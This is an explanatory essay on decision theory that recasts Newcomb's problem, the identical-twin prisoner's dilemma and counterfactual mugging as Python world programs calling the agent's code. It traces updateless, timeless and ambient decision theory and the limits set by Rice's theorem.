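# Decision problems written as programs that call the agent's code

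## Newcomb's problem and the idea of writing a decision problem as code

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Its test cases are mostly short stories about boxes, coins and prisoners, some of which philosophers have debated for decades. In 2009 and 2010, a handful of people on the discussion site LessWrong began writing these stories as computer programs. They treated a decision problem as a program that computes an outcome and, in doing so, runs the agent's decision procedure as a subprogram. The best-known theory to come out of this work is updateless decision theory (UDT). Of these stories, Newcomb's problem did the most to prompt it.

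### The two boxes

A player faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor that is never wrong forecast the player's choice. If it foresaw one-boxing, it put the million in the opaque box, and if it foresaw two-boxing, it left that box empty. The contents can no longer change, and the player knows all of this.

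| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Nozick required only that the predictor be almost certainly right. Assuming a perfect predictor simplifies the arithmetic without changing the disagreement. Nozick restated the two standard arguments more briefly in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), a *Scientific American* column made up largely of Nozick's comments on readers' letters.

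One argument goes by the evidence. A player who takes only the opaque box can be sure that the predictor foresaw it, and therefore sure of the million. A player who takes both can be sure of finding the opaque box empty. Evidential decision theory (EDT) makes a general rule of this: choose the act whose performance would be the best news about the outcome. It scores an act *a* as

V(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · u(*o*),

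where *o* runs over the possible outcomes, u(*o*) is how much the player values each one, and P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of *o* given that the player does *a*. Counting value in dollars, one-boxing scores 1,000,000 and two-boxing scores 1,000, so EDT takes one box.

The opposing argument starts from the fact that the million is already in the box or it isn't. If it is there, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 against $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking both yields $1,000 against nothing. Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead either way, and decision theorists say that it *dominates*. Causal decision theory (CDT) agrees, because its rule is to choose the act with the best expected causal effects. It scores an act as

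U(*a*) = Σ P(*k*) · u(*a*, *k*),

where *k* runs over the ways things might stand outside the act's causal reach. Those probabilities stay put whichever act the player is considering. If *p* is the player's probability that the opaque box is full, one-boxing scores 1,000,000*p* and two-boxing scores 1,000,000*p* + 1,000. No value of *p* closes the gap, so CDT takes both.

Nozick sided with two-boxing, partly because choosing an act for what it is evidence of looks absurd in some cases. Suppose a man knows that his father was either S, who carried a gene for a fatal disease, or T, who did not. The same gene inclines its carriers towards scholarship. The man would somewhat rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he reasons that choosing the academic life would be a sign of having the gene, so he chooses baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild" because no career can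 change who the man's father was. Anyone who takes one box therefore needs to explain how Newcomb's problem differs from this case.

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, identified a structural difference between Newcomb's problem and a similar case about a gene and chewing gum. Suppose the player can make an unbreakable resolution before the predictor makes its prediction. Even a follower of CDT would resolve to take one box, since the resolution causes the predictor to fill it. But nobody has a causal reason to resolve in advance not to chew gum, because the resolution wouldn't affect whether they have the gene. This difference doesn't yet show that one-boxing is right for a player who made no resolution and now stands before the boxes.

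One-boxers also point out that they end up with more money. The usual reply is that the predictor simply rewards irrationality, much as it might pay people for believing that the sky is green. In the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009), the computer scientist Gary Drescher found that reply suspect. A student can complain of being cheated if an exam gives points only for wrong answers, but a player in Newcomb's problem is told about the rigging beforehand and can take it into account.

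The problem remains unsettled. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to *Scientific American*, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both, while most of the rest rejected the problem as impossible or inconsistent. Among professional philosophers surveyed in 2020, more took both boxes (39.0%) than one (31.2%), according to the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*.

### What the story leaves open

Part of the trouble is that the two sides may be picturing different situations. Nozick never specified how the predictor works. It could be a graduate student from another planet who measures brains, or it could be God. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) adds a genie and a mind-scanning supercomputer. A God who sees the future might be responding to the choice itself, in which case the choice causes the forecast, backwards in time, and CDT recommends one box. An alien who measured the player's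 brain last week is responding to the brain as it was then. Several of the letter-writers noticed something like this and said their choice would depend on whether the forecast came before or after they had started thinking about the problem.

The statistician Radford Neal, in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), needed thirteen conditions to specify the problem, including that the predictor is part of the physical world and that it is equally accurate about both kinds of player. The equal-accuracy condition addresses an objection from the philosopher Isaac Levi, who pointed out in 1975 that "highly accurate" can mean more than one thing. If 99 out of 100 people take both boxes, a predictor that always forecasts two-boxing is right 99% of the time but has no skill. J. L. Mackie went further in 1977 and concluded that no conceivable situation fits everything the story naturally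 suggests. Neal disagrees, but his answer depends on how the predictor works. He recommends both boxes if the forecast rests on ordinary statistical patterns, and one box if the predictor simulates the player's thoughts. If that is even roughly right, a version of the story that leaves out how the predictor works has no single answer.

People also disagree about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. A two-boxer who walks away with $1,000 says, "If I had taken only the opaque box, I would have got nothing." A one-boxer looking on says, "If you had taken only the opaque box, it would have been full." To judge between them, we have to know what to hold constant while imagining the other choice. The two-boxer holds the contents of the box constant, while the one-boxer holds constant the fact that the predictor is never wrong. Both are facts in the story, but they can't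 both stay true if the choice changes, because with a perfect predictor nobody ever lands in the top right or bottom left cell of the table.

Philosophers call such statements counterfactuals, and formal theories also rely on them. *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* (Dorst 2013) describes one common version of CDT, which computes expected utility from the probabilities of counterfactuals. Any uncertainty about what the counterfactuals mean therefore carries over into the recommendation. Drescher thought the crucial step was finding the right "would be-if" relation for making choices. David Lewis and Judea Pearl had each proposed a formal account of counterfactuals, but Drescher doubted that either was necessarily the right one for this purpose, and he offered no formal replacement in the talk.

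### Programs, calls and inputs

A program is a list of instructions exact enough for a machine to carry out. Programmers usually break a long program into *functions*, which are named pieces of code that each do one job. A function may take some information in, its *input*, and it hands back a result, its *output*. When one piece of code runs a function and uses the result, that is a *call*. Here are two functions in the programming language Python:

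```
def double(x):
    return 2 * x

def total():
    return double(3) + double(4)
```

The first function, `double`, takes a number and returns twice that number. The second, `total`, takes no input, so its brackets are empty. It calls `double` once with the input 3 and once with the input 4, gets 6 and 8, and returns 14. If someone rewrites `double` so that it triples its input, `total()` will return 21, even though its own code is unchanged. A change in what a function returns affects all the code that calls it.

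Both functions are *deterministic*, meaning that the code and the input allow only one possible output. `double(3)` is 6 on any machine on any day. Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) illustrates a consequence of this with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to work out 123 × 456. Someone who sees 56,088 on the Mars display knows what the Venus display shows before light could travel between the planets. Neither calculator affects the other, but both carry out the same computation, so a person who hasn't done the multiplication is missing a single fact that determines both displays.

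Drescher argues that a deterministic program can make choices. He asks the listener to imagine a virtual world, run by a computer, in which an agent stands between fruit and a cliff. The program settles in advance everything that will happen there, but the agent still works out what would follow from a step each way, and it steps towards the fruit because of that calculation. For Drescher, choosing is just this kind of calculation. On this view, saying that the agent makes no choice because the result was settled beforehand is like saying that a computer doesn't really add up a column of figures because the sum was settled beforehand.

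Writing the agent's calculation as one function, and the rest of the story as code around it, removes some of the vagueness. The programmer must specify how the forecast is made, and one natural way is to call the agent's own function. The "if" question also becomes more definite, since it is now about what the whole program would return if this function returned something else. This is progress, but less than it may appear, because a deterministic function never returns a different output for the same input.

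### From Nozick to Nesov

In his 1969 paper, Nozick presented Newcomb's problem and asked how it differs from cases like the father and the gene. In *Good and Real* (2006), Drescher added a mechanical view of choice and argued that an agent can sensibly act for the sake of something that its act guarantees but does not cause, such as another player's cooperation. He later described the book's theory as a sketch and as a modified form of evidentialism.

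Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) shifted attention from the physical act to the computation behind it. Under TDT, an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation it carries out, wherever that computation runs. Formally, TDT adds nodes to Pearl's causal diagrams to represent the unknown results of computations, such as the product that both calculators are working out. People on LessWrong were discussing TDT well before they could read it. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (August 2009) opens by saying that there was little hope of TDT appearing soon, and Yudkowsky posted his first summary that same month as a follow-up to Dai's post.

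The programming approach properly begins with Dai's post. The agent is a piece of source code, S, that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sense data, and must return an output Y. The universe is a program that calls S, and the agent picks the Y that makes this program run the way the agent prefers. If the agent is unsure which program the universe is, it considers several. Dai left the task of working out the consequences of each Y to an unspecified "mathematical intuition". The approach was later named updateless decision theory because the agent never explicitly revises its probabilities when it receives an observation.

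A year later, Vladimir Slepnev's *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (August 2010) gave an explicit procedure for a simple case. It has two short Python functions, `world()` and `agent()`, and the agent reads the source code of both and looks for mathematical proofs about what follows from each of its possible actions. In *Controlling Constant Programs* (September 2010), Vladimir Nesov then stressed that a world program of this kind has no input for the agent's choice, or for anything else. Its code alone determines what it returns, so the agent has to discover for itself which parts of the world depend on what it does. Slepnev's post had already credited the idea to Nesov, under the name "ambient control".

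### Two more stories

The prisoner's dilemma is older than Newcomb's problem. Two players each decide, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect, and each cares only about their own money. In Drescher's version, both get $99 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $100 and the other gets nothing. In the identical-twin form, the second player is an exact copy of the first. Both are deterministic, receive exactly the same inputs, and decide in separate rooms.

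Philosophers came close to this case long before anyone wrote it as code. David Lewis argued in a 1979 paper that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem. Leslie (1991) imagined a perfect double in the other half of the universe who throws a stone whenever the person on this side does. Leslie called this relation "quasi-causing" and held that it is as good as real causing for getting things done.

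Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) introduced the other story, in which a perfect predictor named Omega tosses a coin. If it lands one way, Omega asks the player for $100 and offers nothing in return. If it lands the other way, Omega pays the player $10,000, but only if it predicts that the player would have handed over the $100 had the toss gone against them. The toss has gone against the player, and Omega is asking for the money. Nesov ruled out two easy reasons to pay. The player will never meet Omega again, so a reputation for paying is worth nothing. The coin also falls the same way in nearly all parallel worlds, so few counterparts of the player could collect the $10,000.

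## The world program and its calls to the agent

### Newcomb's problem in code

Vladimir Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, is only a few lines long. With its conditionals put into standard Python, it reads:

```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The function `agent()` returns 1 for taking only the opaque box and 2 for taking both. The double equals sign tests whether two values are the same. The line that begins `box1` puts $1,000 in the transparent box whatever the agent does. The next line, the predictor, runs `agent()`, leaves the opaque box empty if the result is 2, and otherwise puts $1 million in it. The last line runs `agent()` again, this time to get the agent's actual choice. `world()` returns the agent's total payout, which is whatever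 is in the opaque box, plus the $1,000 if the choice is 2.

To solve the problem, we replace each call to `agent()` with the same constant and work out what `world()` returns. With 1 in both places, `box2` is 1,000,000, the last line adds nothing, and `world()` returns 1,000,000. With 2 in both places, `box2` is 0, the last line adds 1,000, and `world()` returns 1,000. An agent that wants money should therefore return 1. This method only requires finding the calls to `agent()`, not knowing how `agent()` works inside.

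The two-boxer hoped to get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes when both were full. For `world()` to return that amount, the call that fills the box would have to return 1 and the call that takes the boxes would have to return 2.

| Call that fills the box | Call that takes the boxes | `world()` would return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| 2 | 2 | $1,000 |
| 1 | 2 | $1,001,000 |
| 2 | 1 | $0 |

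But `agent()` is deterministic and takes no input, so both calls return the same value. The last two rows, in which the predictor is wrong, therefore never happen. They could happen if `agent()` tossed a real coin or received different inputs in the two calls, but Slepnev's set-up allows neither.

Commenters on the post asked why an agent would need anything more complex than substitution. One proposed that the agent write dummy programs that always output 1, always output 2, and so on, run the world with each dummy in place of the agent, and return whichever number gave the best result. Slepnev, whose own agent searches for proofs, granted that proofs add little in worlds like this one. They help when the predictor computes the same output with different code, because then there is no second call to find. The dummy method is reliable only if the world depends only on what `agent()` returns.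 A world that inspects the agent's source code or measures its running time could treat the real agent differently from a dummy with the same output.

The code specifies exactly how many times the agent's procedure runs and what the world does with each result. It also shows that the order of the calls doesn't affect the outcome. Slepnev's function fills the box first, but if a programmer moved the second call to the top, stored its result, and filled the box afterwards, `world()` would still return the same two numbers for the same two outputs.

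In the philosophers' version, Neal considers it crucial that the player has ample time to think after the predictor has irrevocably set up the boxes. Thinking done earlier might causally influence the prediction, and then EDT and CDT need not disagree. For the same reason, Neal dismisses Slezak's proposal for a predictor that detects decisions in the brain's electrical activity 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of them. Neal thinks less than half a second is a ridiculously short time to allow. The amount of time makes no difference to someone solving `world()` by substitution.

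### Identical twins

A prisoner's dilemma between exact copies is just as easy to write. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

```
def twins():
    mine = agent()
    other = agent()
    if mine == "C" and other == "C": return 3
    if mine == "D" and other == "D": return 2
    if mine == "D" and other == "C": return 5
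    return 0
```

The program again calls `agent()` twice, but here each call is a player's move rather than a prediction, and `twins()` returns the first player's payoff. That payoff is 3 if `agent()` returns C (cooperate) and 2 if it returns D (defect). Both calls return the same move, so the payoffs 5 and 0, which require different moves, can't occur, just as the mixed rows couldn't in Newcomb's problem. The agent should therefore cooperate, even without goodwill towards its twin, because the only payoff in the program is its own.

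The standard argument for defecting is again dominance, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives in general form. Let *p* be the probability that the twin cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 3*p*, and defecting is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 2, which is 2 more for every *p*. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) does the same calculation with slightly different payoffs and attributes the problem to CDT holding *p* constant while the agent's own move varies, although the two moves have to match.

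In the program, the argument for defecting replaces `agent()` with a constant on one line and leaves the other line alone. Benja, a commenter on Slepnev's post, had come to see this as a mistake. Benja used to model a decision by taking the state of the world at the moment of choosing, replacing "me" with a version that had decided on X, and letting physics run from there. But if Omega has just made two physical copies of someone and set them to play each other, this procedure replaces only one copy, and it recommends defecting. Benja called this a "physical" counterfactual and wanted a "logical" one instead, meaning what would happen if this computation returned a different result. A different result would change both lines at once, but Benja admitted that it was far from obvious what the question meant.

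Changing one line is sometimes right. Soares and Fallenstein point out that someone editing one twin's code after the copying should make it defect, but someone writing the code that both twins will run should make it cooperate. A CDT agent that could rewrite itself before being copied would turn itself into a cooperator, because the change would carry over to the copy. After the copying, it would decline to make the same change, because each copy now treats the other's decision as independent of its own. CDT's recommendation therefore depends on whether the copying has happened yet, which `twins()` does not specify.

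The agent can't look up what its twin will do before making its own decision. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) has a version of the case in which the player knows that the opponent has identical source code. The player can be sure that the code will produce the same policy in both of them, but can find out what that policy does only by deciding.

### Wei Dai's general scheme

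Both programs so far have no inputs, and in both the agent knows exactly what world it is in. Wei Dai had already set out the general case in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. It asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI, with access to its own source code, and to work out what to return. "Run the source code" is no answer, since the question is what that code ought to be. S, X and Y are the agent's source code, its input and its output, as before. The scheme's other symbols are these:

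- **P1, P2, P3, …** are the world programs the agent cares about.
- **E1, E2, E3, …** are execution histories. E1 is a record of how P1 runs, E2 of how P2 runs, and so on.
- **U** gives a number to each complete list of histories ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩, according to how much the agent would like the programs to run in that way.
- **P_Y** is a probability distribution, in spite of the letter it shares with the programs. For each candidate Y, it gives the probability of each list of histories if S returns Y on input X.

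The agent then returns the Y for which this sum is largest:

Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩) · U(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩),

where the sum runs over all the possible lists of histories. The shape is that of any expected utility formula, including those of EDT and CDT. What sets Dai's rule apart is that P_Y concerns the output of a computation, wherever the world programs happen to use it.

Newcomb's problem has one program, `world()`, and X is empty. If Y is 1, P_Y gives probability 1 to the history in which both calls return 1 and the player leaves with $1,000,000. If Y is 2, it gives probability 1 to the history in which the player leaves with $1,000. In each case the sum has only one term, which was already found by substitution.

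The sum matters when the agent is unsure which program describes its universe. Suppose it might be P1, Slepnev's `world()`, in which the box-filler runs `agent()`, or P2, in which the opaque box gets the million whatever `agent()` returns. Let U be the money won in each program, weighted by *w* for P1 and 1 − *w* for P2. Returning 1 (one-boxing) wins $1,000,000 in both programs, so it scores 1,000,000. Returning 2 wins $1,000 in P1 and $1,001,000 in P2, so it scores 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*w*. One-boxing therefore scores higher whenever *w* is more than one in a thousand.

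Weights of this kind work only when the agent's preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in another. Dai let U take the whole list of histories at once so that an agent could also care about combinations, for example by wanting something to happen in at least one program. Because U takes histories and not just returned numbers, the agent can have preferences about anything that happens while a program runs.

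### The part Dai left blank

The hard part is finding P_Y, which has to come from the "mathematical intuition" that Dai left unspecified. Dai called the question of how to reason under mathematical uncertainty "an open problem" and used expected utility as a placeholder until somebody solved it. Another open problem was how to translate preferences about the physical universe into preferences about programs.

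For `world()`, the intuition only has to find two calls and do some addition. In general, it has to assign sensible probabilities to the consequences of a false statement. S is deterministic, so it returns just one Y on input X, and for every other Y the statement "S returns Y" is mathematically false. Ordinary conditional probability doesn't help an agent that already knows the statement is false. Soares and Fallenstein note that a well-informed agent in a deterministic world gives probability zero to the actions it won't take, and that probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero are undefined. In 2015 they knew of no fully satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals.

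It isn't enough for the intuition to believe only true things, either. A commenter under Slepnev's post gave this example:

```
def world(): return 1000 if agent()==1 else 5
```

The agent should return 1. But suppose its mathematical intuition gives 99% probability to each of these statements: "if `agent()` returns 1, `world()` returns 1" and "if `agent()` returns 2, `world()` returns 5". The agent prefers 5 to 1, so it returns 2 and gets 5. The second statement is then true, and so is the first, because in logic an "if" statement with a false first half counts as true. The intuition gave high probability to two true statements, yet the agent got 995 less than it could have. A good mathematical intuition therefore needs more than accuracy about such statements.

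### Whether the code assumes the answer

A two-boxer may object that Slepnev's world program builds one-boxing into the problem. The argument for taking both boxes holds the contents fixed and varies the choice, but Slepnev wrote the contents and the choice as calls to the same function, so neither can vary without the other.

The number of times a world program calls the agent can change what even a CDT agent does. The LessWrong post *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* (ADT, or ambient decision theory, is a close relative of UDT) sketches a CDT agent that reads world programs. The agent evaluates each function in the program for a limited number of steps and replaces any that take too long with unknowns. Its own output is one of these unknowns. It assumes some probabilities for the others and picks the output that does best. When a reader asked what happens if the program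 calls the agent twice, the author replied that even CDT will then take one box, and will cooperate with its twin, because it can see that it directly influences both places. The author added that, to model the twins properly, the second player should be a function with a different name and the same source code.

The different name changes this agent's choice. It can't find out what its copy does by running it, because the copy would try to run a copy too, and so on without end. The agent therefore has to treat the predictor's output as a separate unknown, and the old CDT calculation puts two-boxing $1,000 ahead again. On this account, both CDT and UDT return 1 in Slepnev's `world()`, so the fact that output 1 wins there is no evidence for UDT over CDT.

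The one-boxer can reply that the story already ties the prediction to the agent's choice. Suppose the predictor's function is named `f()`. If `f()` returned 1 while `agent()` returned 2, the predictor would be wrong, but in the story it never is. So `f()` always returns the same value as `agent()`, and every program faithful to the story has the same two outcomes as Slepnev's. The tie is just as strong under a different name, though an agent that looks only for its own name would miss it.

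This reply is right about a perfect predictor if "perfect" means right about any program that might be put in the agent's place, and not merely about the players so far. A predictor that runs `agent()` meets this standard. The essay *Functional Decision Theory*, a two-boxer's attack on the theory of that name (another relative of UDT), gives the example of a predictor that goes by whether the player once had a professor who took both boxes, and that has matched every player's choice so far. The line that fills the box would read the player's college records and contain no call to `agent()`. Substitution leaves those records unchanged, so output 2 wins by $1,000. Reading the records isn't equivalent to Slepnev's second call, because if somebody swapped the agent's program and left the records alone, the prediction would stay the same even if the new program chose differently.

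That also partly separates Newcomb's problem from Nozick's case of the man whose father may have carried the gene. In a program for his case, no call to `agent()` sets the father's identity, so the man can choose the academic life. One-boxing does better in a world program when the writer has described a predictor that runs the agent; an act doesn't do better merely because it is good news. Somebody who thinks the predictor works differently should write a different program.

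A committed two-boxer can accept all of this and still take both boxes. Soares and Fallenstein list several decision theorists, including David Lewis, who hold that it is rational to defect against a perfect copy of oneself. These theorists accept that the copies will match but deny that this bears on what to do. They also don't have to imagine an agent whose code returns one thing while its body does another. *Functional Decision Theory* quotes the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who says that when a causal theorist asks what would happen if the player took one box, the player's decision function does output one-boxing in the imagined scenario, while the content of the box stays the same.

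For a player who takes both boxes, that means imagining an empty box in front of an agent whose function returns 1. This could happen in the physical world if the predictor made a mistake. It can't happen in Slepnev's `world()`, because the line that fills the box would have to run `agent()`, get 1, and leave the box empty anyway. CDT can still compare such cases, but the program can't produce them. Substitution compares only the two outcomes it can produce, which seems the better way to choose when the program accurately describes the situation.

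There is a separate dispute about how much it should matter that the predictor is perfect. Many people are inclined to take one box if the predictor is infallible but both if it is merely very good. *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* argues that treating the two cases differently is irrational and results from a well-documented cognitive illusion. If so, two-boxers who switch to one box when they see Slepnev's program should either do the same with a very good predictor or take both boxes in both cases.

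## Dependence on the agent where no call appears in the code

Substitution solves Slepnev's `world()` because the program calls `agent()` for both the prediction and the choice. It doesn't work when the predictor gets the agent's answer by running a different program. Vladimir Nesov built the examples in *Controlling Constant Programs* around that case.

### A program with nothing to adjust

A control problem usually comes with a formula that contains variables. A heating engineer, for example, might have a formula that gives a room's temperature for every valve setting, and use it to find the best setting. `world()` takes no input, so it has no variable to set. It is what Nesov calls a constant program, because its code fixes the one number it returns.

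The world can depend on the agent just as much when its code contains no call to `agent()`. Since `agent()` takes no input, a programmer could replace each of the two calls with the agent's own code. The resulting program would be longer but would return the same number as before. A reader would have more trouble finding the agent's choice, because nothing in the program would be labelled as that choice.

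### Three more versions of Newcomb's problem

Nesov's first variant changes one name:

```
def world2():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The predictor now runs `agent2()`, which is known to return the same output as `agent()` but may differ from it in every other way. For example, the function `double` could return `x + x` instead of `2 * x` without changing its output.

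Suppose an agent looks for its own name in the code and finds it only in the last line. It then treats the prediction as a fixed unknown. As in the usual CDT calculation, two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead, so the agent returns 2. But `agent2()` also returns 2, so the opaque box is empty and the agent gets $1,000. The agent did the arithmetic correctly but wrongly held the prediction constant while varying its own output, even though the two programs always return the same value.

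The second variant gives the agent's action a marked place:

```
def world3(action):
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if action == 2 else 0)
```

The programmer passes the output of `agent()` to `world3` as its input, `action`. This looks like the engineer's formula, with `action` as the valve. Trying both values of `action` gives the same misleading comparison as before, because `agent2()` is held fixed while `action` changes. Nesov calls this *explicit dependence bias*, which means giving priority to the dependence shown in the notation over others that matter just as much.

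As a remedy, Nesov plugs the agent back in with a third variant, `world3'()`, which takes no input and contains only the line `return world3(agent())`. Replacing the name `world3` with its code gives the same program as `world2()`. This change removes the suggestion that somebody has already found all the dependences, but it doesn't reveal how the prediction depends on the agent. Someone who keeps looking only for the agent's name will still take both boxes.

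| Program | Where the action enters | Where the prediction enters | Choice if only the visible `agent()` or `action` varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| `world()` | call to `agent()` | call to `agent()` | one box |
| `world2()` | call to `agent()` | call to `agent2()` | both boxes |
| `world3(action)` | the input `action` | call to `agent2()` | both boxes |
| `world3'()` | `agent()`, passed to `world3` | call to `agent2()` | both boxes |

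One formal version of causal decision theory takes much the same form as `world3(action)`. Soares and Fallenstein describe the procedure as drawing a diagram of causes with a single node for the agent's action, cutting the links from that node back to its causes, setting the node to each possible action in turn, and working out what follows. If the prediction and the action share a cause but neither causes the other, changing the action does not change the prediction. Soares and Fallenstein object that this neglects constraints that are logical rather than causal. They think such constraints are common wherever others know something about how the agent decides and act on what they expect it to do.

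### Controlling a constant

Nesov uses the limits of the agent's knowledge to explain how it can control a number that was never going to be different. The code of `world2()` fixes its output, but the agent may be unable to work that output out. The agent also usually can't infer whether a statement about its own decision, such as "`agent()` returns 1", is true, but it can make the statement true or false as it likes. Because `agent2()` returns the same output as `agent()`, this statement implies that `agent2()` returns 1, the opaque box is full, and `world2()` returns 1,000,000. By deciding to return 1, the agent makes the statement and everything that follows from it true.

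Nesov named this *ambient control*, and the theory that studies it ambient decision theory. The agent has no given location from which it acts on the world. It acts through any part of the world whose properties follow from facts about its decision. At first, therefore, "the agent is nowhere and everywhere", and part of its task is to find where it has influence. A commenter assumed that a world program must contain at least one call to `agent()`, presumably the one for the real choice. Nesov replied that even this call could be replaced by a third equivalent program, `agent3()`. The world program would then never mention the agent, but the reasoning in favour of one box would be the same.

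The code of `world2()` gives no basis for saying, as a two-boxer may, that the agent controls the last line but merely infers what is in the box. Both lines belong to a constant program, and in both cases the agent reasons from "`agent()` returns 1" to what the line computes. The two-boxer may have good reasons to treat the lines differently, but those reasons depend on facts about causation that aren't in the code.

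Matching outputs aren't enough to give the agent control. Suppose that `agent()` returns 1 and that `agent2()` is the single line `return 1`. The outputs match only by luck. An agent that reads this code can see that the box will be full whatever it does, so it should take both boxes, and then the outputs no longer match. For the argument in `world2()` to work, the agent has to know that the two programs return the same value before it knows what that value is.

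### Computational and logical consequences

Wei Dai had already drawn the underlying distinction in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai asks what follows if the agent's code S, on input X, returns Y instead of Z. Most immediately, any program that calls S with input X receives Y. Someone who knows that program's code can then work out how receiving Y instead of Z changes the rest of its run. Dai calls these effects the *computational consequences* of Y.

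*Logical consequences* are a wider class than computational consequences. Suppose a program P' never calls S but calls S', which always returns the same output as S for the same input. Dai argues that the choice of output for S must then also affect how P' runs. In these terms, an agent that two-boxes in `world2()` has traced only the computational consequences of its output.

S' may reproduce only part of S's output. Dai mentions an S' that returns just the first bit. If S returns two bits, the first for whether to take one box or both and the second for whether to shake the predictor's hand afterwards, a predictor running this S' can fill the box correctly but can't predict the handshake. When S compares its four possible outputs, the contents of the box should depend only on the first bit.

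In Dai's other example, S' agrees with S on only some inputs. Suppose S' returns the same output as S when the input describes a transparent box containing $1,000, and returns "both boxes" for every other amount. S then has a reason to take one box when it sees $1,000. If it sees $900, the prediction is "both boxes" whatever S does, so S might as well take both. For the same two programs, then, whether the prediction depends on S can vary with the input.

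Functional decision theory rests on a similar idea. As Neal describes it, an agent should choose its decision function's output, taking into account that the same function may be in use elsewhere, such as in a predictor's accurate model of the agent. Neal adds that not every such use matters, so the agent needs to find only those that affect the outcome. In a case about smoking, for example, other people may share the agent's decision function, but their decisions don't affect the agent's outcome.

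### Why an agent can miss a dependence

The crudest way to look for equivalents is to compare source code letter by letter. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a player called CliqueBot that does this. Each player in the game can read the other's code, and CliqueBot cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. No player can exploit it, but two CliqueBots whose programmers encoded programs differently would defect against each other.

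CliqueBot could carry a list of acceptable programs, but no list would be complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* notes that every computable function has infinitely many programs. One way to produce them is to pad a program with steps that add a number and then subtract it. For example, `2 * x + 5 - 5` and `2 * x + 6 - 6` both compute `double`.

A cleverer method would look at what programs do instead of how they are written. But no method can do this correctly for every pair of programs. To see why, suppose that somebody had a perfect checker, which takes any two programs and reports whether they always agree. Now take any program `q()` and write:

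```
def f():
    q()
    return 1

def one():
    return 1
```

If `q()` eventually stops, `f()` returns 1 and agrees with `one()`. If `q()` runs forever, `f()` never returns anything, and the two disagree. The checker would therefore reveal whether any given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do that, so the perfect checker can't exist either. Rice (1953) proved the general result in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. It covers every property that concerns only what a program computes, except properties that all programs have or that none has. This includes the property "always returns the same output as `agent()`".

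How much this limits an agent depends on the case. If `agent()` and `agent2()` take no input and are both sure to stop, an outsider can run them and compare the results. The agent can't use this method on itself, because it would have to finish its decision before making it. If the programs take inputs and there is no limit on the possible inputs, even an outsider has no general method for settling whether they agree on all of them. This is true even when both programs are certain to stop every time. Rice's theorem still allows proofs that particular pairs agree, and many of these proofs are short. FairBot, a player in Barasz and colleagues, acts on proofs about its opponent, so it cooperates even with versions of itself in other programming languages.

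In the post *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs*, the CDT and UDT agents differ only in this search. The CDT agent can only run code for a limited number of steps. The UDT agent also has a Correlator, which looks for proofs, up to some maximum length, that two pieces of code return the same thing. Without a Correlator, the CDT agent can't tell that `agent2()` in `world2()` returns the same thing it does.

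The author suggested in the comments that a Correlator might only need to run code and compare source text. Another commenter gave a counterexample. `f() + g()` always equals `g() + f()`, but an agent too weak to run either function can't learn this by running them, and comparing the texts doesn't help because they differ. The agent needs to know that the order of addition doesn't matter. The author showed how to derive that rule by comparing definitions, but conceded that the agent would then have to work with arbitrary pieces of code, not only those in the world program.

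An agent that fails to find a dependence is still affected by it. The two-boxer in `world2()` gets $1,000 whether or not it could have proved the dependence. One way to help such an agent is to tell it that the programs agree. Nesov allows that an agent may know facts about the world program that it couldn't derive from the code, or couldn't derive in time. A human player in the perfect predictor story likewise learns that the predictor is never wrong without seeing how it works.

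The other option is to let the agent act on a probability, as Dai's scheme does. Suppose the agent is unsure whether `agent2()` is equivalent to it, and that the prediction doesn't vary with the agent's choice if the two aren't equivalent. The calculation is then the same as it was for an agent unsure which of two world programs it was in. With these stakes, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever the probability of equivalence is more than one in a thousand.

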